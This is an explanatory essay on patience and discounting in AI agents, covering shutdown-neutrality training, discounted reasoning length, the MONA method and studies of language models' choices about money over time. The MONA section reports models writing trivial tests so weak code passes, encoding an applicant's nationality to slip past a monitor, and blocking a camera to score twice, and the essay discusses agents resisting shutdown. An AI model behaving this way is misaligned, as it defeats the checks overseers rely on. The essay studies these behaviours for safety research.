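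Suppose an agent plays the same game twice, choosing a short or long version each time. It earns 1 for playing well, but only ½ the second time if it picks the same length again. If it always picks the long version, it earns 1.5 in total. If it picks each with probability ½, it expects 1.75, and no other probability does better.

Thorstad describes the set-up that Cullen and colleagues used. An agent moves around a grid and collects coins for a limited number of steps, and it can extend the game by moving onto a button. The researchers scored each agent in two ways. Neutrality is the entropy of its choice of length,

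−Σ Pr(L = l) log₂ Pr(L = l),

where Pr(L = l) is the probability that the game lasts l steps. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, one that chooses the longer 90% of the time scores 0.47, and one that always makes the same choice scores 0. Usefulness measures how many coins the agent collects as a share of the most it could have collected in a game of that length, averaged over the lengths it chooses. According to Thorstad, the trained agents came close to the best possible score on both measures.

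This is good evidence that the training method can produce the intended random choices in small grids, but weaker evidence about shutdown resistance in more capable agents. Outside the grid, the proposal requires an agent to consistently refuse to give up utility for a better chance of staying on. A grid agent that chooses lengths at random doesn't yet have that policy.

Thorstad objects that the method makes agents perform worse. In his example, the game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button. Suppose the agent can collect one coin in the short game and two in the long one. A standard agent presses the button and collects both coins, while the trained agent presses it only half the time and collects 1.5 coins on average. The trained agent still gets the maximum Usefulness score because it collects as many coins as it can for each game length. Thorstad compares it to someone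 who decides not to pay tax because she would be better off not paying whether or not she goes to jail. She ignores that paying makes jail less likely, just as the agent ignores that pressing the button gives it more time.

If the long game contained 100 coins, the trained agent would average 50.5 and the standard agent would get all 100. As Thorstad says, the number of coins lost has no upper limit, although with two lengths the share lost stays below half. The loss could be larger outside the grid. If the agent thinks the button might not work, it considers both lengths possible even after pressing it. If the detour then means collecting even one coin fewer at each length, an agent that compares lengths separately never presses the button.

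Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected number of coins reflects usefulness in the ordinary sense better than their Usefulness score does. Thorstad reads this as a compromise on the requirement that the agent pursue its goals competently, and doubts that the compromise is worth making without better evidence that agents will resist shutdown.

The loss is also more serious when nobody else can extend the agent's time. In the grid, the agent loses the later coins because only it can press the button. In ordinary use, operators who want later gains can leave the agent running, and the agent can still be patient within the time they give it. Operators lose the most under the proposal when they don't realise that a longer run would be worthwhile, or when an accidental shutdown is imminent and only the agent could prevent it in time.

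## Training and measuring patience in artificial agents

Designers who want an agent with a particular patience can choose the discount factor used in reinforcement learning, but the trained agent may turn out more or less patient than that factor implies. The training discount factor, γ, determines how the learning algorithm scores the agent's behaviour. With γ = 0.99, for example, the algorithm gives the next step 0.99 of the weight of the current one. A separate discount factor, δ, describes the trade-offs the trained agent makes.

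### Why γ doesn't fix δ

Suppose designers train the fact-finding agent to choose between the quick search, ⟨6, 2⟩, and the index, ⟨3, 6⟩. The index scores higher for every γ above 0.75, so training with γ = 0.8 and training with γ = 0.99 can produce the same agent. We can't predict from either value how that agent would treat a reward a thousand steps away, because its training included no such reward.

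A high discount factor γ doesn't guarantee patience. If every training episode lasts ten steps, an agent trained with γ = 1 has only learned to give up reward now for rewards that arrive within ten steps. Its behaviour in longer episodes depends on how it generalises.

An agent trained with γ = 0, so that only the current step's reward counts, can still act as if later steps mattered. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) compare this to language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) yet write coherent paragraphs.

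### Discounting to shorten a model's reasoning

Language models that solve maths problems often write out long chains of reasoning first, which takes time and computing power. In the usual training, a correct final answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, whatever the length. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, multiplied this reward by γᴷ, where K is the number of reasoning tokens. If a model answers correctly with probability p, and its correct answers take L reasoning tokens on average, its expected reward for γ close to 1 is roughly

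p × (1 − (1 − γ)L).

Suppose a model can reason for 100 tokens and be right 80% of the time, or for 300 tokens and be right 90% of the time. If reward is discounted by a factor of γ per token, the longer reasoning earns more when γ²⁰⁰ is above 8/9, or γ is above about 0.9994. Training with γ = 0.9999 favours the longer reasoning, and training with γ = 0.999 favours the shorter. If the model could also be right 90% of the time after 200 tokens, every γ below 1 would favour that over 300. So a γ just below 1 is enough to remove padding, and a lower one also removes reasoning that helps.

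Ayoub and colleagues prove the general version with Blackwell optimality. When the model has finitely many policies to choose from, any policy that is optimal for every γ close enough to 1 has the highest possible accuracy, and the shortest successful answers among policies with that accuracy. They then trained four models with and without discounting. Some of the results were:

| Model and test | Accuracy, no discounting | Accuracy, discounting | Tokens, no discounting | Tokens, discounting |
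|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.06% | 91.07% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.87% | 81.07% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.80% | 64.55% | 491 | 385 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.00% | 19.33% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4, OLYMPIAD | 36.91% | 35.67% | 1,060 | 708 |

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Qwen's answers became 22% shorter and Llama's 13% shorter, at practically the same accuracy. The gain on AIME 2025 amounts to fewer than two more correct answers, but it looks large because the competition has only 30 problems.

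Accuracy was preserved partly because of how Ayoub and colleagues chose γ. They reported the value that gave the shortest answers among those that kept accuracy in training at least as high as without discounting. In a separate test with a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, lower values of γ shortened the answers further but could make them less accurate. Discounting the whole response instead of only the reasoning lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, because the model sometimes left out required formatting or dropped zeros from long numbers.

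Calling the resulting models impatient would be a mistake. The discounted Qwen model still writes about 170 tokens, though it gets no reward for correctness until the final answer. Its training discounted tokens of reasoning, not days or years, so nothing in it favored money this week over money next month. The experiments measured accuracy and length, so they can't show whether the model's preference between the two changed.

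### Foresight from an overseer

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", sets the discount factor γ to 0 and adds foresight through the reward instead. After each action, the agent gets its immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later.

Suppose an overseer scores the fact-finding agent's first step by adding the facts it yields now to the facts the overseer expects later. The quick search yields six now and an expected two later, for a score of 8. Building the index yields three now and an expected six later, for a score of 9, so training with γ = 0 favours the index. If the overseer gave later facts half weight, the quick search would score 7 and the index 6, and training would favour the quick search. In both cases the agent learns the overseer's patience. If we measure its utility by reward, it gives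 the next step no weight, but if we measure it by facts, it may give up three now for four more later.

This arrangement is meant to stop agents from learning plans that earn a high reward in ways their designers wouldn't want. Suppose the agent could spend the first step tampering with the counter so that it records 20 facts at the second step. Ordinary training with γ near 1 would reinforce tampering. Under MONA, tampering earns nothing at the first step unless the overseer approves of it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that training with MONA gives an agent no incentive to influence later states or rewards, though the agent still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive. By the same reasoning, MONA gives an agent no incentive to disable its shutdown button for the sake of later reward, unless the overseer would approve.

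Researchers tested MONA in three small environments. In one, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for valid tests, and then for code that passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, so that poor code would pass. With MONA, the model earned less reward but wrote better code, as judged by tests it hadn't written.

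In another experiment, the same kind of model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to grant the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode the nationality in the rewritten text. It described identical finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality caught almost nothing. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality. Both models received the same rewards at each step, so the difference came from whether the rewrite got credit for the reward from the loan decision.

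The third environment was a grid in which an agent had to push a block into a hole while a camera watched. The agent could score twice by first pushing a block in front of the camera. In this environment, Farquhar and colleagues could vary how many steps ahead the training looked. With accurate approval, one step was enough for the agent to do the intended task, and longer horizons led it to block the camera. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but there was still some horizon at which it did well without cheating.

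The overseer's approval must not depend on what happens later. When the researchers based approval on the decisions of a frozen copy of the loan model, the coded descriptions came back, because the descriptions influenced the copy too. If the overseer let each episode run to its end and calculated approval from the rewards, MONA would be equivalent to ordinary training even though γ is 0.

The evidence comes from two-step tasks and a toy grid, and the researchers had to prompt the programming model to be a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing code that looks up the expected test answers. It also limits what an agent can learn. For example, in 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a brilliant move that baffled experts at first, and an overseer is unlikely to have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues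 didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time because they thought people could still detect and correct those systems' cheating. They also warned that MONA only removes an incentive to make long-term plans, which an agent might still make for other reasons.

### What choices reveal about a discount factor

If an overseer can reward an action now for its later effects, an observer who sees only the agent's choices may be unable to work out its discount factor. Suppose an agent with δ = 0.9 values the quick search at 7.8 and the index at 8.4. Each row below changes the discount factor and the first-step utilities, but the second step is still worth 2 after the quick search and 6 after the index.

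| Discount factor | Quick search, first step | Index, first step | Total for quick search | Total for index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 8.4 |
| 0.5 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 7.8 | 8.4 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 3 | 7.8 | 8.4 |
| 1 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 7.8 | 8.4 |

All four agents build the index, and their preferences for doing so are equally strong. Each first-step utility is the total value of an action minus the discount factor times the value of what follows. Pitis uses this calculation to show that suitable rewards can reproduce an agent's optimal behaviour under any fixed discount factor below 1.

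We also can't tell from a model's short reasoning whether training penalized delay or effort. Ayoub and colleagues point out that a small penalty per step is equivalent to discounting in their setting. With γ = 0.999, a correct answer worth 1 earns about 0.905 after 100 reasoning tokens. With no discounting and a penalty of 0.001 per token, it earns 0.9.

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour, but different rewards can lead to the same behaviour even if the researcher knows the discount factor γ. The researcher can assign any number Φ to each situation, with Φ = 0 once the task has ended, and add γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation) to every reward. In the discounted sum, the new terms cancel except for −Φ(starting situation), so every plan from that start changes in value by the same amount and the best plan stays the best. If γ is also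 unknown, even more reward functions can fit the behaviour.

To learn more, an observer has to limit what the utilities can be. In Bleichrodt and colleagues' theorem, for example, δ is unique because the same utility function applies at every step and depends only on what the agent gets at that step. The rewards in the table don't meet this condition because they also depend on what the agent will get later.

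Economists who estimate discount factors often look for a variable that changes an agent's future prospects but not its current utility, which they call an exclusion restriction. Suppose we can vary y, the number of facts the index yields at the second step, and we know that each fact counts equally. An agent with discount factor δ is indifferent when 3 + δy = 6 + 2δ, which gives y = 2 + 3/δ. If it switches to the index when y passes 5.3, its δ is 0.9, and if it switches only at 8, its δ is 0.5. An agent that has learned that building indexes earns approval might build the index whatever y is. Without the assumption that facts count equally, the switching point could reflect how the agent values facts as much as how patient it is.

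### Asking language models about money

Researchers who measure patience in language models mostly borrow questions about money from human psychology. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave models a standard set of 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. They fitted a hyperbolic discount function to the answers, with delay measured in days. The estimated discount rate, κ, was 0.0025 for Qwen3-4B and 0.0016 for Qwen3-8B, a Gemini model and a Claude model. An earlier study estimated 0.013 for people. At these rates, a delayed sum would lose half its value after 400 days for Qwen3-4B, 625 days for the other models and 77 days for people.

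A finer measurement gave a very different result from these figures, which seem to show that the models are five to eight times more patient than people. Rios-Sialer and colleagues varied the later sum in the same 27 questions, up to 20 times the immediate one, until the model's answer switched. For Qwen3-4B, the median κ was 0.018, seven times the questionnaire estimate and slightly above the human figure, and the highest single estimate was 0.657. For Qwen3-8B, they found a switching point for only 8 of the 27 questions. They didn't test people this way, so we can't conclude that Qwen3-4B is less patient than people. But a stable preference should produce similar estimates under both methods.

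Asking the models to reason first didn't solve the problem. After reasoning, Qwen3-4B chose $31 today over $620 in a week, explaining that immediate money could meet immediate needs. When the researchers told it to answer as a heroin user, it once argued for taking $14 today but then answered "later". Also in that role, Qwen3-8B chose to wait 117 days for the same sum it could have had immediately, and described the wait as practice in impulse control.

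A good fit between a discount curve and such answers is also weak evidence that a model discounts in that way, because a flexible curve may fit almost anything. *Theory as data compression* (2026) points out that discount functions with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in the range of patterns they generate.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) measured models' patience without assuming a discount function. They varied the delay and the premium for waiting, which is the percentage by which the later sum exceeds the earlier one, and estimated how each affected the chance that a model would wait. Qwen3-4B needed a smaller premium for a longer wait. No constant discount factor δ produces this pattern when utility is proportional to money, because the required premium rises with delay if δ is below 1, and the agent needs no premium if δ is 1 or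 more. Qwen3-8B did need a larger premium for longer delays, although it discounted short delays very little.

Both of these models reasoned before answering. Tak and colleagues had found that reasoning made models satisfy standard conditions for rational choice, such as Completeness and Transitivity, more often, and that models often failed to satisfy them without it. So even a model that satisfies these conditions more often may give answers about time that make little sense.

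### Choices with a deadline

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models take account of a deadline. They offered models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a sum from $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. Some prompts gave no deadline, and others gave one between a month and fifty years away. If the deadline is one, two or five years away, only the smaller sum arrives in time, so an agent should choose it no matter how patient it is.

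Each of 30 models answered 960 prompts, of which 288 had one of those three deadlines. On these, the main model in the study, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, chose the sum that would arrive too late 47% to 53% of the time. It did so because it almost always picked whichever option came first, not because the choice was hard for it. When the researchers swapped the order of the options, it switched to the other sum in at least 94% of cases. Several larger models, including the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3, chose the sum that would arrive in time 95% to 100% of the time.

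The researchers argue that the Claude models followed a crude rule, taking the smaller sum for any deadline under ten years and the larger one otherwise. But a model that worked out which sums would arrive in time would make the same choices, since the larger sum arrives in exactly ten years. The smaller Claude models provide better evidence for the researchers' view, because they became sensitive to the order of the options at deadlines of 20 and 50 years, when both sums arrive in time. Claude Opus 4.7 did not become sensitive to the order, and chose the larger sum at least 97% of the time.

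When the prompt gave no deadline, the order of the options still determined many of the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the larger, later sum 94% of the time when the smaller one came first and 17% when the larger one came first. Its overall figure of 55% is therefore almost useless as a measure of its patience. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and Claude Opus 4.7 chose the later sum more than 90% of the time in either order.

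### Prompts and steering

Models' answers also depend on what users ask for. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model's choices change between prompts that emphasise the future and prompts that emphasise the present. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later options when the prompt emphasised the future, but only partly adjusted their choices to the identity or location of the person they were deciding for. Models that reasoned correctly about time orientation also tended to favour the future when they answered for themselves as AI decision-makers.

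A model that follows such instructions may be a better assistant, because its users differ in patience. But its answers are then evidence about the prompt at least as much as about the model.

Researchers can also shift a model's answers without changing the prompt. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) started with 400 questions that each had a short-term and a long-term answer, such as what a team can deliver in 30 days and where it wants to be in ten years. They recorded Qwen3-32B's internal activity as it processed each answer, then subtracted the average for short-term answers from the average for long-term ones. They could add the resulting direction to the model's activity, or subtract it, while the model answered new questions.

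They then asked the model whether to take a sum now or a larger one after a delay of between an hour and ten years. Without steering, the model waited only if the later sum was at least about 2.67 times as large, a gain ratio in dollars averaged over the delays. Strong steering towards the long term reduced this ratio to 1.12, and equally strong steering towards the short term raised it to 8.34. The effect was largest for long delays. With a ten-year delay, the model steered towards the short term always took the money now, even when the later sum was 100 times as large.

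Steering in random directions had smaller effects that didn't consistently make the model more or less patient. So the model seems to have an internal feature that affects such choices, and the feature carries over from questions about plans to questions about money. Rios-Sialer and colleagues report a similar effect in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, where steering made a long-term answer about 3.4 times as likely relative to a short-term one.

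It is less clear that this feature is patience. Mráz and Shenk acknowledge that their long-term answers were often also more abstract and less urgent, so steering may have changed the general style of answer. Their strongest interventions were also large, more than a third the size of the model's normal activity. On a travel-planning test, moderate steering towards the long term produced somewhat more sensible itineraries, but the strongest steering made them worse. Even without steering, the average gain ratio rose from 2.67 to 3.22 when the model sampled its answers at random instead of always giving the most likely one.

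### Do the answers show a preference over utility?

*Utility Engineering* (2025), which includes temporal discounting among the values it examines, argues that language models have coherent value systems that go beyond repeating biases in their training data. The studies of money and delay give limited support for this. Some models, such as Claude Opus 4.7, make the same choice whichever option comes first. But for the smaller Qwen models, which researchers have studied most closely, estimates of patience change with how the question is asked, and sometimes the choice depends only on the order of the options. The newest models in these studies, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors, which may answer more consistently.

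Even perfectly consistent answers wouldn't show how a model weighs utility now against utility later, because choices about money can depend on the interest rate alone. Choosing 100,000 dollars in ten years over 20,000 dollars in six months earns about 18% a year. GPT-5.4 chose the later sum 62.5% of the time when it was 100,000 dollars and every time when it was 300,000 dollars, which earns about 33% a year. This pattern may reflect sound financial reasoning rather than patience.

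The model also doesn't receive any money. Mráz and Shenk wrote their prompts as requests from a user who has an offer and wants to know what to choose. An adviser who recommends waiting is judging what is in the client's interests, and could give the same advice however patient she is herself. None of these experiments required a model to give up something it was pursuing to get more of it later.

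A more direct test would let the fact-finding agent pause its own work to rebuild its search tools. If the agent cares only about the number of facts it finds, counts each one equally and believes that it will keep running, a higher δ makes it willing to pause for longer. Researchers could vary the length of the pause, the size of the improvement and the order in which they describe the options, and check whether the same δ explains all its choices. They would also need tasks unlike those in its training, since an agent that has merely learned to approve of better tools might stop to improve them however long it took.
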